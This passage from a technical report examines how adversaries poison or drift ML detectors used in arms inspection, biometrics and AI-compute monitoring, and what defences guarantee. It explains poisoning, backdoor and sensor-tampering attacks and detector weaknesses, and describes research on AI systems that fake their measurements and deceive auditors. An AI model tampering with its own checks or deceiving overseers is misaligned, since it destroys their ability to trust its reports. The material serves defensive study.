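This works because she chooses her call at random each time, with equal odds, and the man can't change those odds by preparing. In the warhead scheme, the same network examines the same object in every round. Only the wall, the equipment and the random noise in the neutron counts change. If the network accepts a particular fake with probability p through a randomly arranged wall, the chance that the fake passes all 16 rounds is p¹⁶, and nothing in the scheme makes p equal to one half.

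| Chance that the fake passes one round | Chance that it passes all 16 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 65,536 |
| 90% | 19% |
| 99% | 85% |
| 100% | 100% |

Even an average of 50% wouldn't justify the figure of 1 in 65,536. If the network always accepts half of the possible fakes and always rejects the other half, a fake chosen at random is as likely to pass sixteen rounds as one, with a 50% chance. The host also doesn't have to choose at random, because it helped to train the network and can probably train a similar one and search in private for a fake that always passes.

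More rounds do help against bad luck, such as an unusually high neutron count in a single measurement. But they also produce more false alarms. If a real warhead has an independent 1% chance of failing each round, it has a 15% chance of failing at least one of the sixteen. Marleau and colleagues estimate that a single measurement in the Princeton protocol could take from tens of minutes to hours, and doubt that inspectors could do many more than tens per object. They also point out that a small, constant misalignment between object and detector could reveal secrets over many measurements. To catch a systematic mistake, an inspector needs a check that doesn't share it, such as one that measures something other than neutrons from fission.

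### Moving the average one step at a time

All these schemes fix the definition of "genuine" before inspections begin. Some detectors keep updating it from the inputs they accept, because equipment ages and normal activity changes. An inspected party that supplies those inputs can gradually shift the definition, like the gang at the border gate.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how quickly an adversary can get a very simple detector to accept a spoof. The detector stores the average of its past inputs and accepts any new input inside a circle of fixed radius around that average. If the spoof lies well outside the circle, the adversary's best move is to submit an input just inside the edge, on the line from the average to the spoof. The detector accepts this input and includes it in the average, which moves the circle slightly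 towards the spoof. The adversary then submits another input just inside the new edge.

Suppose the detector starts with n honest inputs and keeps its whole history. The first planted input is one of n + 1, so it moves the average by r/(n + 1). The next moves it by r/(n + 2), and so on. After T planted inputs, the total shift D, measured in radii, is

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + T) ≈ ln(1 + T/n).

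Solving for T gives T ≈ n(e^D − 1), so the effort grows exponentially with the distance. If the detector instead gives every new input a fixed weight of 1/n, so that old inputs gradually lose influence, each planted input moves the average by r/n. Then D = T/n, and the effort grows only in proportion to the distance. The following numbers are for a detector that starts with 1,000 inputs.

| Shift of the average | Planted inputs needed if all history counts | Planted inputs needed if each new one has weight 1/1,000 |
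|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2 radii | about 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 5 radii | about 147,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 radii | about 22 million | 10,000 |

After a shift of two radii, the detector accepts a spoof that was originally three radii from the average. A monitor that took one reading from a GPU every 30 seconds would collect 2,000 readings in less than 17 hours and 6,400 in a little over two days. A shift of ten radii would take 21 years if the detector keeps all its history, and three and a half days if it doesn't. Keeping all the history is much safer against large shifts, but Kloft and Laskov note that it also makes the detector slow to adjust to legitimate changes, and adjusting to them is the reason for updating it.

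Honest inputs can hold the average in place. Suppose the adversary supplies a share ν of the inputs to the fixed-weight detector, and the rest are honest and centred on the original average. When the average has moved by D radii, each new input shifts it further by

(r/n) × [ν − (1 − ν)D]

on average. The shift stops growing when the bracket reaches zero, at D = ν/(1 − ν). An adversary with 20% of the inputs can move the average by only a quarter of a radius, and one with half of them by one radius. This assumes that the detector goes on accepting all the honest inputs, which becomes less realistic as the circle moves away from them. Kloft and Laskov also prove that a limit on the adversary's share caps the damage, and their experiments with real web traffic and attacks agreed with their theory.

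If the inspected party supplies every input, ν is 1 and there is no cap on how far the detector can drift. The party can also avoid the most obvious warning sign, the rejection of typical inputs, by no longer sending the old kind of reading. At a bank, by contrast, a detector that had drifted by more than one radius would start to reject typical customers, and they would complain.

### Biometric templates that update themselves

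Face-recognition systems on phones have the same weakness. A phone stores a template of its owner's face, and some phones add new pictures to the template after they unlock, to keep up with beards, glasses and age. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes how someone with occasional access to the phone can exploit these updates.

The attacker needs one photograph of the owner. He designs coloured glasses that make the recognition network accept his face as the owner's. The phone adds the new picture to its template of the owner's face, which moves the template slightly closer to the attacker's face. He repeats this with glasses that alter his face less each time, until the phone accepts him without any. A liveness detector doesn't stop the attack, because a living person is in front of the camera every time.

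Lovisotto and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims with three recognition networks. They counted an attack as successful when the system accepted at least half of the attacker's ordinary pictures. An attacker who knew the network succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten planted pictures. An attacker who had to design the glasses on a different network succeeded in about 15%. The researchers added the glasses to existing photographs by computer, so success with real glasses might be lower, although they used only colours a printer could reproduce.

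Ten pictures have much more effect here than in the previous example, partly because a face template is built from few pictures. The formula for a detector that keeps its whole history gives about 64 planted inputs to shift a template of ten pictures by two radii, and about 6,400 to shift a template of a thousand. The attacker may also need a much smaller shift.

In earlier versions of the attack, the attacker's face replaced the owner's in the template. The owner could no longer unlock the phone and would probably enrol again, erasing the attacker's work. Lovisotto and colleagues' version barely changes the owner's access or the system's ordinary error rates.

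Their countermeasure checks the direction of successive updates to the template. Honest changes in lighting or pose tend to push the template in various directions, while planted pictures keep pushing it towards the attacker. The check caught over 99% of attacks after two planted pictures, but its equal error rate was between 7% and 14% because some honest changes, such as a growing beard, also push in a constant direction. An attacker who knew about the check might be able to evade it by taking a less direct route, but would need more visits to the phone.

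Another defence is to demand separate evidence before each update. Windows Hello, Microsoft's login system, requires a PIN or password before it changes the stored face, so a stranger in coloured glasses can't alter it by looking at the camera. An inspector has no password that only an honest host would know, so before she lets new data change her reference, she needs evidence that the host couldn't have prepared, such as another random draw from deployed missiles or readings from authenticated sensors in the plant.

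## How much poisoning a training method can withstand

A developer who has to train on data from outsiders can try to remove the poison before training, or to train the model so that a small amount of poison can't change its answer.

### Removing examples that look unusual

In *data sanitising*, a filter scores each training example for how unusual it is and discards, say, the most unusual 5% of each class. The reasoning is that poison must differ from the honest examples to change what the classifier learns.

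Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five such filters. One discards examples far from the average of their class, and another does the same but measures distance only along the line between the two class averages. A third discards examples far from their nearest neighbours, a fourth discards those that fit badly with a classifier trained on all the data, and a fifth discards those that depart from the data's main patterns of variation.

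The shine-and-flatness example shows how such filters can fail. The gang's four planted photographs, which score 8 on both scales, lie twice as far from the poisoned "genuine" average of 4 as a typical live face, so a filter based on distance from the average would probably catch them. But a filter that measures the distance to the third-nearest neighbour would find a distance of zero, because the four photographs have identical scores. To it, they look like the most normal pictures in the set. (Koh and colleagues used the fifth-nearest neighbour, so the gang would need six.)

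The gang can also get past the first filter by planting more photographs with less extreme scores. If it plants eight that score 5 on both scales, the "genuine" average becomes 3.5, which is 1.5 from both the planted photographs and the typical live face. The boundary still moves from a total of 8 to 9.5, so the two photographs with totals of 9 get through.

Koh and colleagues automated this search. They looked for the poison that would raise the test error most while staying within the filter's limits. In one version, they first chose a bad classifier that fits the training data well, then calculated which examples would lead the training algorithm to it. Since the bad classifier fits the poison too, discarding badly fitting examples doesn't help. With 3 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones, the error of a linear spam filter rose from 3% to 24%, and that of a classifier of film reviews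 from 12% to 29%, despite the filters. Older attacks, designed without filters in mind, failed against the same defences. The attacker in these experiments knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure. Nobody inspected the poisoned examples, which might have looked odd to an expert.

Filtering has worked well against a less careful attacker. In *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in a program that recognises spoken commands by adding a faint clap to about 5,400 of 85,511 training recordings and changing their labels to "left". Without a defence, the program classified recordings with the clap as "left" 99.75% of the time. Their filter groups recordings by sound, ignoring the labels, and discards any recording whose label differs from its group's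 majority label. It removed 99.72% of the poisoned recordings and 5.5% of the clean ones, and the attack success rate fell to 0.25%.

The filter works because a word with a faint clap still sounds like that word, so the false label stands out. When the clap was five times as loud, the filter removed only 0.02% of the poisoned recordings, and the attack succeeded 99.51% of the time. The louder clap probably made them sound so alike that they formed their own groups, in which "left" was the majority label.

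Removing most of the poisoned recordings may do nothing to stop an attack. An older filter in the same study removed 70% of them, along with 43% of the unpoisoned recordings, and the attack still succeeded 99.51% of the time. A few dozen of the 5,400 poisoned recordings were enough to raise the success rate sharply.

Clean-label poison is harder to filter because its labels look correct. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of clean-label poisoned images. Their filter starts from 22 images that an expert has examined closely, two of them confirmed as poison, and discards any image that resembles the known poison more than the known clean images. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Against poison meant to make a model misclassify one chosen picture, the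 filter found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average and discarded no more than 2% of the data.

It did less well against clean-label backdoors, which still worked 13% to 46% of the time, compared with 90% to 94% without a defence. On a dataset with 200 classes, it found only half of the poison. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to make new poison less like the examples already found. No filter can overcome the Kearns and Li limit, because the training data are the same in both of their worlds.

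### Splitting the data and taking a vote

A different approach leaves the poison in the data but limits how much each example can influence the result. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) does this in three steps.

1. Calculate a number, called a hash, from each training example, and use it to assign the example to one of k parts. For images, they add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by k.
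2. Train one model on each part. Sort the examples and fix the random seed first, so that the same examples always produce the same model.
3. Let every model vote on a new input, and return the class with the most votes.

An example's hash depends only on that example and assigns it to a single part. If an adversary inserts one example, the other k − 1 parts are therefore unchanged, and their models vote as before. The inserted example can change at most one vote, however extreme it is. The same holds for removing an example. Altering an example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one and inserting another, possibly in a different part.

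A changed vote does the most damage when it moves from the leading class to the runner-up, because the margin then shrinks by two. If the leading class has a votes and the runner-up has b, then after r insertions the counts are at worst a − r and b + r. The leader still wins if

a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b)/2.

Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 that a picture is a spoof. Fifteen insertions could tie the vote at 25 to 25, and sixteen could reverse the result. The vote therefore tolerates 15 insertions if the agency counts ties as "spoof", and 14 if it counts them as "genuine".

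The agency can use this result without a clean copy of the data. If the models trained on the poisoned data vote 40 to 10, and the gang inserted at most 14 examples, removing those examples would not have changed the answer. This also works against backdoors. If the gang plants ten photographs of people in red-framed glasses, at most ten models can learn the trigger. The gate still rejects a photograph with the glasses if the other 40 models classify it as a spoof.

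The guarantee requires many small parts when the adversary controls a large share of the data. Even a unanimous vote of k models tolerates only k/2 insertions, so tolerating r insertions takes at least 2r parts. The full training set for Jamdar and Belman's voice detector had 25,380 recordings. If an adversary had inserted 20% of them, or 5,076, the developer would need at least 10,152 parts with an average of 2.5 recordings each, and all 10,152 models would have to agree. Only 2,580 recordings in that set are genuine, so at least 7,572 of the models would have trained on no genuine speech. If the adversary had altered existing recordings instead, the number of parts would double.

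In general, if the adversary inserted a share η of the N examples, the developer needs at least 2ηN parts, so each part averages at most 1/(2η) examples.

| Share of the data that the adversary inserted | Largest possible average number of examples per part |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 5% | 10 |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 500 |

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more data doesn't help if the adversary's share stays the same. It does help if the adversary can contribute only a fixed number of examples. Tolerating 250 insertions takes at least 500 parts, and each part would have 100 examples in a dataset of 50,000 but 2,000 in a dataset of a million.

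Other methods may not be able to do much better. If a learner needs at least n clean examples to classify some input correctly, then a training set of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones, according to the *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022). Splitting the data into parts of about n examples comes within a constant factor of that limit, provided the models trained on those parts learn from as few examples as possible.

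If the conjecture is right, the best way to tolerate more poison is to use a learner that needs fewer examples. Pretrained models are an obvious choice, and *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) develops guarantees for adapting them with only a few examples. The developer then has to trust the data used for pretraining.

### How much poison the guarantees cover so far

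Researchers usually report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right and provably would still get right after a given amount of poisoning. The table shows how much poison Levine and Feizi could allow before certified accuracy fell to 50%.

| Training data | What the adversary may do | Parts | Accuracy on test inputs | Changes tolerated at 50% certified accuracy |
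|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | Insert or remove examples | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 (0.7% of the data) |
| 39,209 traffic signs | Insert or remove examples | 50 | 89.2% | 20 (0.05%) |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | Insert or remove examples | 50 | 70.2% | 9 (0.02%) |
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs | Change labels only | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 (0.8%) |

Splitting the training data into more parts does not always increase protection. Using 250 parts instead of 50 for the CIFAR-10 photographs lowered ordinary accuracy to 55.7% and the number of changes tolerated from 9 to 5, because each model had too little data to learn from and the votes became closer. Training took about a minute and a half per part on one graphics processor, or 75 minutes for all parts in the 50-part split.

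The last row shows much higher tolerance because the adversary can change only the labels, not the photographs. Every model can learn from all the photographs without labels, and only the labels have to be split among the models. A specialised version for telling handwritten ones from sevens tolerated 5,952 changed labels out of 13,007, or 46%, for every test image it classified correctly. Ones and sevens presumably form two clear groups even without labels, so the labels are needed only to identify which group is which. Forgers try to make their spoofs blend in with genuine inputs, so a spoof detector is unlikely to do as well.

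Levine and Feizi's calculation assumes that one changed label is always enough to flip a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, replace this assumption with the true number for a certain kind of very wide network. In the two-class case, the network's answer is the sign of

Σ yᵢqᵢ,

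where yᵢ is the label of training example i, written as +1 or −1, and qᵢ is the weight of that example in deciding about the new input. Changing a label reverses the sign of its term. To find the smallest number of changes that would flip the answer, they reverse the largest terms first. If the terms are 5, 4, 3 and −1, the total is 11. Reversing the 5 leaves 1, and reversing the 4 as well gives −7, so the answer tolerates one changed label but not two.

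On CIFAR-10, one version with ten parts tolerated 219 changed labels for half of the images it classified correctly, compared with 173 for 1,000 parts. Both figures are below the 392 that Levine and Feizi reported with a different kind of model, so the main gain is that a developer needs far fewer models. A single network trained on all the data did better in one respect, because the researchers could still guarantee some of its answers after 1,000 changed labels (2% of the data), while the earlier method guaranteed none beyond 500.

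Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether splitting the data helps when the underlying model is already robust. Their calculation took between 5 seconds and almost 2 minutes per test image on CIFAR-10, depending on the number of parts. A weapons inspector could wait two minutes for a guarantee about one object, but a border gate couldn't hold up each traveller that long. The guarantee is also exact only for infinitely wide networks, though the error shrinks as real networks get wider.

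For ordinary training, exact guarantees exist only on a very small scale. In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) write the adversary's choices, every training step and the final test as one optimisation problem. Solving it gives the most harmful attack possible and a proof that no other attack does more harm. They have done this for small linear models, with the random seed and the order of the data fixed. Their earlier method, *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025), handles larger networks by calculating a range of possible values for each parameter after every step, but the ranges can become so wide that they guarantee nothing. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) proves that even for a linear classifier, finding the smallest number of changes that would reverse one decision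 is NP-complete, so nobody knows an efficient method that always works.

None of these experiments tested a spoof detector, and they mostly cover smaller amounts of poison than the backdoor attacks on face and voice systems used, which were 1% or more. A certificate could currently protect a border agency against a gang that slipped a few photographs into a large dataset, but not against the company that supplied the dataset.

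### What a certificate does not cover

A certificate guarantees that a limited amount of poison did not change the answer, but not that the answer is right. Suppose a weapons inspector trains 50 models on reference objects supplied entirely by the host, all of them fakes. The models accept the next fake by 50 votes to 0, and she calculates that this result would survive at least 24 insertions. Her certificate is valid, but it is not evidence that the object is genuine.

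All the models can also be wrong when none of the training data is poisoned. If the border agency has never collected examples of silicone masks, all 50 models may classify a mask as a live face, and the certificate will be as strong as it is for a real traveller.

A certificate also doesn't rule out evasion. A forger can leave the training data alone and look for a photograph that most of the 50 models accept. For the same reason, *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that the protection against backdoors holds only if the trigger can't fool models trained without poison. If red-framed glasses reflect enough light to hide the flatness of a photograph, they may fool the models whether or not the gang has poisoned the training data.

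The agency also has to know how many examples the adversary could have inserted. A vote of 40 to 10 is safe against 14 planted examples, but the agency can't tell from the vote whether the gang planted 14 or 400. If anyone can contribute data by opening an account, the agency has little basis for assuming a limit.

### Checking that the training followed the declared plan

All these guarantees assume that someone trustworthy runs the training. A customer who pays another company to do it can't check the result by training again, because two honest runs that start from different random numbers end with different parameters. But short stretches of training can be repeated, so in *Proof-of-Learning* the trainer saves the model at regular intervals and a verifier re-runs some of the stretches in between. Later researchers found ways to forge these records with less computation than honest training.

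*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a new version of this idea. The trainer first declares the dataset, model design and training procedure. During training, the trainer records cryptographic fingerprints of the saved models so that nobody can change them later. The verifier then picks ten stretches of 50 steps at random, re-runs them on the declared data and compares the results. The verifier also trains their own model and checks whether the statistics of the submitted run look similar.

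The researchers tested three small networks, each with about 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. One classified particle-physics data, one told cats from dogs, and one reconstructed handwritten digits. In the poisoned runs, the trainer secretly corrupted 10%, 30% or 50% of the training examples by changing the labels or, for the digits, inverting the images. SciCheck rejected all 405 of these runs. It rejected no honest runs of the physics and digit networks, but it rejected 4.4% of those of the cat-and-dog network, where small differences in the processor's arithmetic made re-runs less exact.

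Perfect detection was possible because the trainer had used different data from what it declared. When the verifier re-ran a stretch of training with the declared labels, the result differed from the trainer's. If the poison had already been in the declared dataset, the results would have matched and the poisoned model would have passed. SciCheck can therefore expose a dishonest training company, but it can't detect photographs that a gang got into the agency's dataset before training.

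The check is weaker when a trainer cheats in only part of the run. If a trainer skips a share s of the training and fakes the record, the chance that ten randomly chosen stretches all miss the fake part is about

(1 − s)¹⁰.

If the trainer fakes 10% of a run (s = 10%), the predicted chance that SciCheck accepts it is 35%, and in the experiments it accepted 31% to 47% of such runs. It accepted 2% to 4% of runs that were 30% faked, and none that were 50% faked. If the trainer tampered with only one stretch, perhaps to plant a backdoor, the verifier would have only a 1.5% to 12% chance of picking it. The verifier can re-run more stretches quickly, since ten took less than 1.5 seconds, but it would have to re-run nearly all of them to be confident of catching one bad stretch.

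The version that Nguyen and colleagues describe also doesn't check that the stretches form one continuous run ending with the delivered model, so a trainer could submit the record of an honest run with a different model. They explain how to close this gap by matching the end of each stretch to the start of the next. They have not tested SciCheck against forgers who design their records to pass when re-run.

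The whole procedure costs 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as training the model once, mostly because the verifier also trains a model. A customer who has the money and data for this might do better to use their own model. The audit is more useful to someone who has to judge another party's model, such as an inspector.

Even a complete re-run of the training might miss the second backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues designed, which works by tampering only with the trainer's random numbers. To rule it out, the customer would have to supply those numbers or check how the trainer generated them.

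## Trusted examples, trusted sensors and protected data

Re-running a company's training can show that the company used the data it declared, but not that those data were true. To find that out, a checker needs evidence that the adversary couldn't tamper with. Even a small amount can help a lot, because the adversary then has to make everything else agree with it.

### Instruments that have to agree

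Nuclear plant operators record flows, weights, temperatures and power levels to run their plants. International inspectors make little use of these records, partly because the operator could have altered them. In *Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Safeguards-Relevant Activities and Spoofing*, Grimes, Otto and Wilson (2022) at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory developed an algorithm that uses a plant's data to recognise activities of interest to inspectors. They then used machine learning to assess how hard it would be to hide those activities with false readings, assuming that inspectors had authenticated some of the instruments and the operator could falsify only the others.

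A few authenticated instruments can constrain the rest because physical laws connect them. Suppose that in one day 100 litres of uranium solution flow into a tank and 80 litres flow on to a second tank, while the operator secretly removes the other 20. The level in the first tank doesn't change. Honest readings have to satisfy two equations:

inflow − outflow = rise in the first tank

outflow = arrival at the second tank.

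| Authenticated readings | False readings that would hide the theft |
|---|---|
| None | Any two readings the operator likes, with the other two calculated to fit |
| Level of the first tank | For example, an inflow of 80 litres instead of 100 |
| Level and inflow | Only an outflow and an arrival of 100 litres |
| Level, inflow and arrival | None, because the outflow would have to be both 100 and 80 litres |

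In general, the operator has to satisfy one equation for each physical relation and has one unknown for each unauthenticated instrument. When there are more equations than unknowns, usually no set of false readings satisfies them all. But an operator who controls every instrument can replay a complete recording from a day of genuine readings, which satisfies every equation.

Measurement errors can hide small thefts. Suppose the operator takes only 2 litres a day and each reading has a random error of about 1 litre. The first equation then has a typical error of 1.7 litres a day, so the loss doesn't stand out. After 30 days the loss is 60 litres and the typical error is only about 9.5, if the errors are independent. But if the inflow meter always reads 2% low, its error hides the theft however long the inspectors wait. Shoman, Cipiti and colleagues found in *Machine Learning for Unattended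 Safeguards Monitoring* (2020) that learned models of a plant worked very well when systematic errors were controlled, but could be more sensitive than traditional statistical tests to how those errors were represented.

Vasili, Dahm and Chatzidakis (2025), in *An Unsupervised Deep XAI Framework for Localization of Concurrent Replay Attacks*, simulated replay attacks on data from PUR-1, a small research reactor at Purdue University. The attacker hid an emergency shutdown from the control room by replaying 20 seconds of earlier, steady readings five times in a row. The attacker falsified between one and six of nine signals, including neutron counts, power and control rod positions. Three signals, which showed whether each rod was moving in, moving out or standing still, were never falsified.

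The detector was an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress normal readings and reconstruct them. It reconstructs unfamiliar combinations of readings badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm. With an error threshold of 0.15, it was 96% to 98% accurate on the six attacks and 97% accurate on normal data.

These figures are less impressive than they look. Each recording lasted about 800 seconds and the attack only 100, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been 87.5% accurate. An operator would also have to choose the threshold using only normal data, on which 0.2 did slightly better than 0.15. At 0.2, accuracy on the one-signal attack fell to 88%, hardly better than never raising an alarm.

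Falsifying more signals did not make the attack harder to detect as long as three of the nine stayed true. Vasili and colleagues did not test a replay of all nine, in which the readings would have agreed with one another, or an attacker who adjusted the false signals to evade the detector. *AI Driven Cybersecurity Framework* (2026) reports weaker results from a broader set of 243 experiments, which covered 12 kinds of attack on reactor control systems, from slow sensor drift to coordinated falsification. The best of four methods had a mean AUROC of 0.785.

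### Examples with known outcomes

A checker who can't protect an instrument permanently may be able to supervise it for a while. If an inspector spends a month at the plant watching every measurement, her records form a *trusted set*, in which the readings match what happened. All later records form an *untrusted set*, in which the operator may have falsified every instrument at once.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem for AI systems. An AI system trained to achieve good measurements might learn to fake them instead of doing its task. This is called measurement tampering. A detector then has to distinguish real successes from fake ones, even though every measurement indicates success in both cases.

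One of their four datasets consists of short computer programs about a diamond in a vault. Some lines of each program are meant to steal the diamond and others to protect it. Three measurements check the shine and hardness of the vault's contents and whether the vault's description contains the word "Diamond". A program can pass all three checks with the diamond gone if it leaves an equally hard rock behind and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description. The training data contained 5,000 trusted programs, with no successful tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Fake successes made up 10% of the untrusted programs and real ones 40%, but the detector had to be trained without labels showing which were which.

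Training a language model only to predict the measurements does not reward it for separating real successes from tampering, because the checks pass either way. One of the more successful methods uses failed tampering as training data. If the hardness check passes and the shine check fails, something like tampering has probably happened but fooled only one check. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise such cases from the language model's internal representation of the program, then used it to look for tampering in programs that passed every check. In another method, they looked for whatever distinguished untrusted successes from trusted ones, hoping that the fake successes would look the strangest.

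In 2023, these methods were tested on four datasets and worked on only some of them. On the diamond programs, four methods beat the simple baselines, although the paper contradicts itself about whether they came close to a detector trained on the true outcomes. On stories about an AI that has to make a profit and may deceive its auditor, learning from failed tampering worked best, but it did far worse than the detector trained on true outcomes, which was almost perfect. That method also beat the baselines on artificially edited texts. No method clearly beat the baselines on the fourth dataset, in which programs passed their tests but could still be wrong.

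The last two datasets contain no strong traces of failed tampering. An inspector might not find any either, because a state can practise on copies of the instruments in private and use only the methods that work.

Later research has applied trusted sets to other tasks, so it doesn't show how much detection has improved on these four datasets. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) looks for unusual behaviour inside a language model without assuming that a trigger causes it. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports good results on a backdoored image classifier and tests what happens when the trusted set is not clean. The table gives the AUROC of its three detectors.

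| Trusted set | First detector | Second detector | Third detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.984 | 0.997 | 0.968 |
| 1% has the attacker's trigger | 0.979 | 0.988 | 0.963 |
| 5% has the attacker's trigger | 0.931 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 5% has a different trigger | 0.983 | 0.997 | 0.966 |

The paper concludes that the method is robust to realistic levels of impurity, which seems fair for accidental contamination. But an adversary with access to the trusted set would plant the most damaging trigger, and the detector that performed best with clean data lost the most performance when the data was contaminated.

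### From the sensor to the classifier

A trusted reading can still be falsified before it reaches the classifier. *Final Report for FY15 Spent Fuel Project Task 12* (Baldwin, 2016) describes what inspectors would need to trust an unattended instrument that measures spent nuclear fuel before disposal. The table includes Baldwin's main protections and two others.

| Protection | Cheating it blocks | Cheating it leaves open |
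|---|---|---|
| Signing each reading inside the instrument | Changing the reading after it leaves the instrument | Putting false conditions in front of the sensor; stealing the signing key |
| Adding a counter or time stamp before signing | Replaying old signed readings | Staging the old conditions again |
| A case that shows any break-in | Opening the instrument unnoticed | Malicious software installed earlier; interference through cables |
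| Comparing the program's source code with an approved copy | Changing that code | Changing software libraries, settings, firmware or hardware |
| Using sensors that the inspectors own | Supplying an instrument built to cheat | Tampering while the host stores or examines the sensor |

These protections depend on one another. If an inspector finds the case broken, she has to distrust every reading since the last successful check, even if the signatures are valid, because the intruder may have copied the key. Some instruments erase the key when they detect a break-in.

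Signed data can also be accurate but misleading. Some instruments need a separate neutron source, such as californium. If the operator swaps the source for one of a different strength, the instrument will measure correctly and sign the result, but the inspector will draw the wrong conclusion about the fuel. Inspectors therefore need independent evidence about everything that affects the measurement. Baldwin found that none of the prototype instruments under development in 2016 met any of his requirements.

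Monitoring AI chips raises the same problem. Rahman and Tajdari assumed that the operator couldn't forge the GPU's own readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress these readings on current GPUs. Protected areas inside processors could in principle keep the measuring software out of the operator's reach, but researchers have repeatedly broken into them, and Nvidia's version isn't designed to resist advanced physical attacks.

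Monfared and colleagues propose timed puzzles instead. The checker sends the GPU a new random problem that requires a known amount of computation, then measures how long the correct answer takes. Because the problem is new, the operator can't replay an old answer. A late answer suggests that the chip was busy, but it doesn't show whether the chip was training a model. An operator might also use a spare GPU to answer. The researchers describe the measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs.

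Sensors outside the computer are another option. A funding proposal on Manifund, a site for research grants, would follow up Rahman and Tajdari's work using sensors for heat, sound, magnetic fields and electric current. Editing a log file would no longer be enough to fool the monitoring, so an operator would have to disguise the work itself or interfere with the hardware. External measurements can also reveal altered software. In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), a detector trained only on the power use of untampered firmware caught 97.1% of 2,000 tampered traces at a false-alarm rate of 5%. All the traces came from one small processor in one session, so the result doesn't show how well the detector would handle ordinary differences between chips.

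In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya tries to avoid relying on any chip that both sides must trust.

1. Inspectors attach simple taps to the data centre's network cables. The taps record signed hashes of the traffic, while the operator keeps the data.
2. The inspectors later pick records at random, and the operator has to produce data that match the hashes.
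3. Isolated computers re-run the selected work and release only the answer that both sides agreed to disclose.

The hashes stop the operator from rewriting the records after learning which ones the inspectors want. They don't cover a computer without a tap, so Cankaya also requires guards, controlled access and random physical inspections. Under this plan, each side would distrust any chip made outside its own country even after inspecting it, so several devices from different supply chains would calculate each hash and compare results.

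### Testing an instrument with random settings

An inspector who brings her own instrument may have to leave it with the host. New START required inspectors to send some equipment 30 days before an inspection, and the host stored it between inspections. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), the inspector tests the whole instrument before and after the host has custody of it.

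Before handing it over, she measures a radioactive source many times with randomly chosen settings, such as the amplification or the time on the clock. She keeps the sequence of settings secret. When she gets the instrument back, she repeats the sequence and compares each new energy spectrum with the old one. If pⱼ and p′ⱼ are the numbers of gamma rays in energy channel j before and after, and there are J channels, then

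difference = (1/J) Σ (pⱼ − p′ⱼ)² / (pⱼ + p′ⱼ).

Radioactive decay is random, so the two counts differ even without tampering. The expected squared difference is about pⱼ + p′ⱼ, so an untampered instrument should score about 1.

Vavrek and colleagues tried two attacks on a gamma-ray detector. In the first, hidden software duplicated 10% of the detected gamma rays between 2 and 3 p.m., the hour of a planned inspection, so that a warhead with a tenth of its material missing would look complete. The researchers repeated 100 measurements with random settings, including clock times from 1 to 4 p.m., and 38 crossed the alarm threshold of 2, compared with none without tampering. The second attack added or removed detections to bring the total close to an expected value. For this test the researchers raised the threshold to 4, probably because changes in the surroundings had shifted the detector's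 response. Of 100 measurements, 70 crossed the threshold, compared with one of 100 without tampering.

The test can reveal a hidden rule only if something activates it, as with a backdoored classifier. The one-hour window covered a third of the clock times. A one-minute window would cover 1/180 of them, and testing at 100 random times would miss it about 57% of the time. The researchers measured caesium-137, which would never have activated a rule that applied only to weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. They suggest testing with uranium and plutonium sources, although these would be harder to use.

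The comparison also assumes that the instrument was sound when the first measurements were made. If someone had already installed malicious software, the two sets of measurements could still match. Vavrek and colleagues made both sets within a few hours in the same place, whereas a real inspector might have to compare measurements made weeks apart in different countries. Systems for measuring warheads also tend to have few adjustable settings, and some show only a red or green light, so the inspector would have fewer settings to vary and less output to compare. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (Li, Vavrek and Peisert, 2026) extends the method to comparisons between detectors, which might allow an inspector to compare the returned instrument with one that never left her possession.

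### A measuring system made of about 500 parts

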